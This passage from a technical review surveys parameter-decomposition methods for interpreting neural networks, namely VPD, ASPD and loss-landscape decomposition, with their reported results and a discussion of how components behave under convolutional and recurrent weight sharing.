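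They also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model, using only two sentences about athletes. Suppressing the subcomponents found for Tiger Woods made the model less likely to complete the sentence with "golf". But when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods". The subcomponents therefore seem to encode the step from athlete to sport, not everything the model has learned about the athlete.

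In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. Their method, VPD, makes two main changes to the stochastic version. It still removes subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It also penalizes subcomponents that are active too often, which discourages one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.

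They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 were active at each position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of original training |
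|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

About 2% of the subcomponents in use can therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but the model loses a good deal of its skill. Many have a recognizable role, such as one that is active on the word "it". Two others together direct attention to recent tokens and are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Their effect spans several attention heads, the units into which designers divide an attention layer.

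Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main decomposition, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is evidence that the method doesn't produce finer pieces just because more subcomponents are available.

The most serious limitation Bushnaq and colleagues report is that some combinations of subcomponents labelled unimportant matter a great deal. They used a search to find the most damaging way to reduce these subcomponents and measured how far the predictions moved. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a standard, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also say that they lack a principled measure of simplicity, and that their map of how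 subcomponents influence one another doesn't yet explain the computation.

They make a related criticism of learned masks, which are trained on a whole set of examples and only have to work when every excluded weight is completely removed. They think it very unlikely that such masks would still work under the most damaging partial removals, a test their own results show to be demanding.

### Choosing between possible decompositions

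In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right. Their method, ASPD, also uses the network's internal activity. It learns features that must reconstruct this activity, and uses each feature to switch one weight component on or off. The components must reconstruct the output of the weight matrix.

To compare the methods, the researchers showed a language model four pieces of text that activated a component and one that activated a different component. The language model had to pick the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing.

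| Decomposed model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. This doesn't contradict Bushnaq and colleagues' results on the small model, because they decomposed all 24 matrices together, whereas the comparison used one weight matrix from each model. But the comparison shows that a component can meet the mathematical aims without having a meaning a reader can recognize.

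ASPD components also allowed more precise edits than VPD components. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD components linked to a chosen feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random components did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

### What a component would describe under weight sharing

Braun and colleagues present parameter decomposition as suitable for any type of network, but none of these papers decomposes a recurrent network. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models as future work. The only convolutional example is in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), which doesn't decompose the weights themselves.

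Their method compares the network's outputs for two images and calculates how changing each weight would affect the difference, which gives a gradient for that pair. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space such that, for any pair of images, a few of them can reconstruct the gradient. The method drops the aim of faithfulness, so the directions don't have to add up to the network's weights.

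Chrisman and colleagues applied the method to one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier, with 100 directions. The reconstruction error was 23%, and 40% of the directions were never active. Some of the others responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, but many were harder to interpret than those from a small language model. The researchers describe the results as mainly qualitative and did little tuning.

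The algebra of convolution shows what a faithful decomposition would look like. *Compressed BC-LISTA via Low-Rank Convolutional Decomposition* (2026), a paper on signal processing, writes each filter as a weighted sum of a few basic filters. The layer slides each basic filter across the signal and adds its responses to the output channels in fixed proportions. Each basic filter, together with its proportions, is a rank-one component that acts at every position.

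In the five-pixel example, the filter (1, 2, 1) could be split into (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first part contributes x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₃ + x₄ to the three outputs, and the second contributes x₂ + x₃, x₃ + x₄ and x₄ + x₅. Any other split also produces parts that slide across the row, so no component can correspond to pixel 3 alone. A component could still correspond to a pattern, such as a DNA motif whose fragments are spread across several filters.

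In recurrent networks, components have one clear advantage over individual weights. The recurrent matrix of the one-step memory has rank one in both sets of coordinates. In the first set, it reads unit 1 and writes to unit 2. In the second, it reads the sum of both units and writes −0.5 times that sum to one unit and 0.5 times it to the other. A mask would have to keep one weight in the first set and all four in the second, but a decomposition can describe either matrix as a single operation that carries the previous input forward.

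Scoring importance separately at each position would tie the scores to positions again, though not always to single ones. In a convolution, each score would refer to one placement of the filter, which covers three pixels in the example. In a recurrent network, removing every component of the input matrix only at the 3 a.m. step has the same effect as replacing the 3 a.m. reading with zero. The researcher would then be testing a change to the input, as Dai and colleagues do when they hide part of an image, rather than a property of the shared weights.
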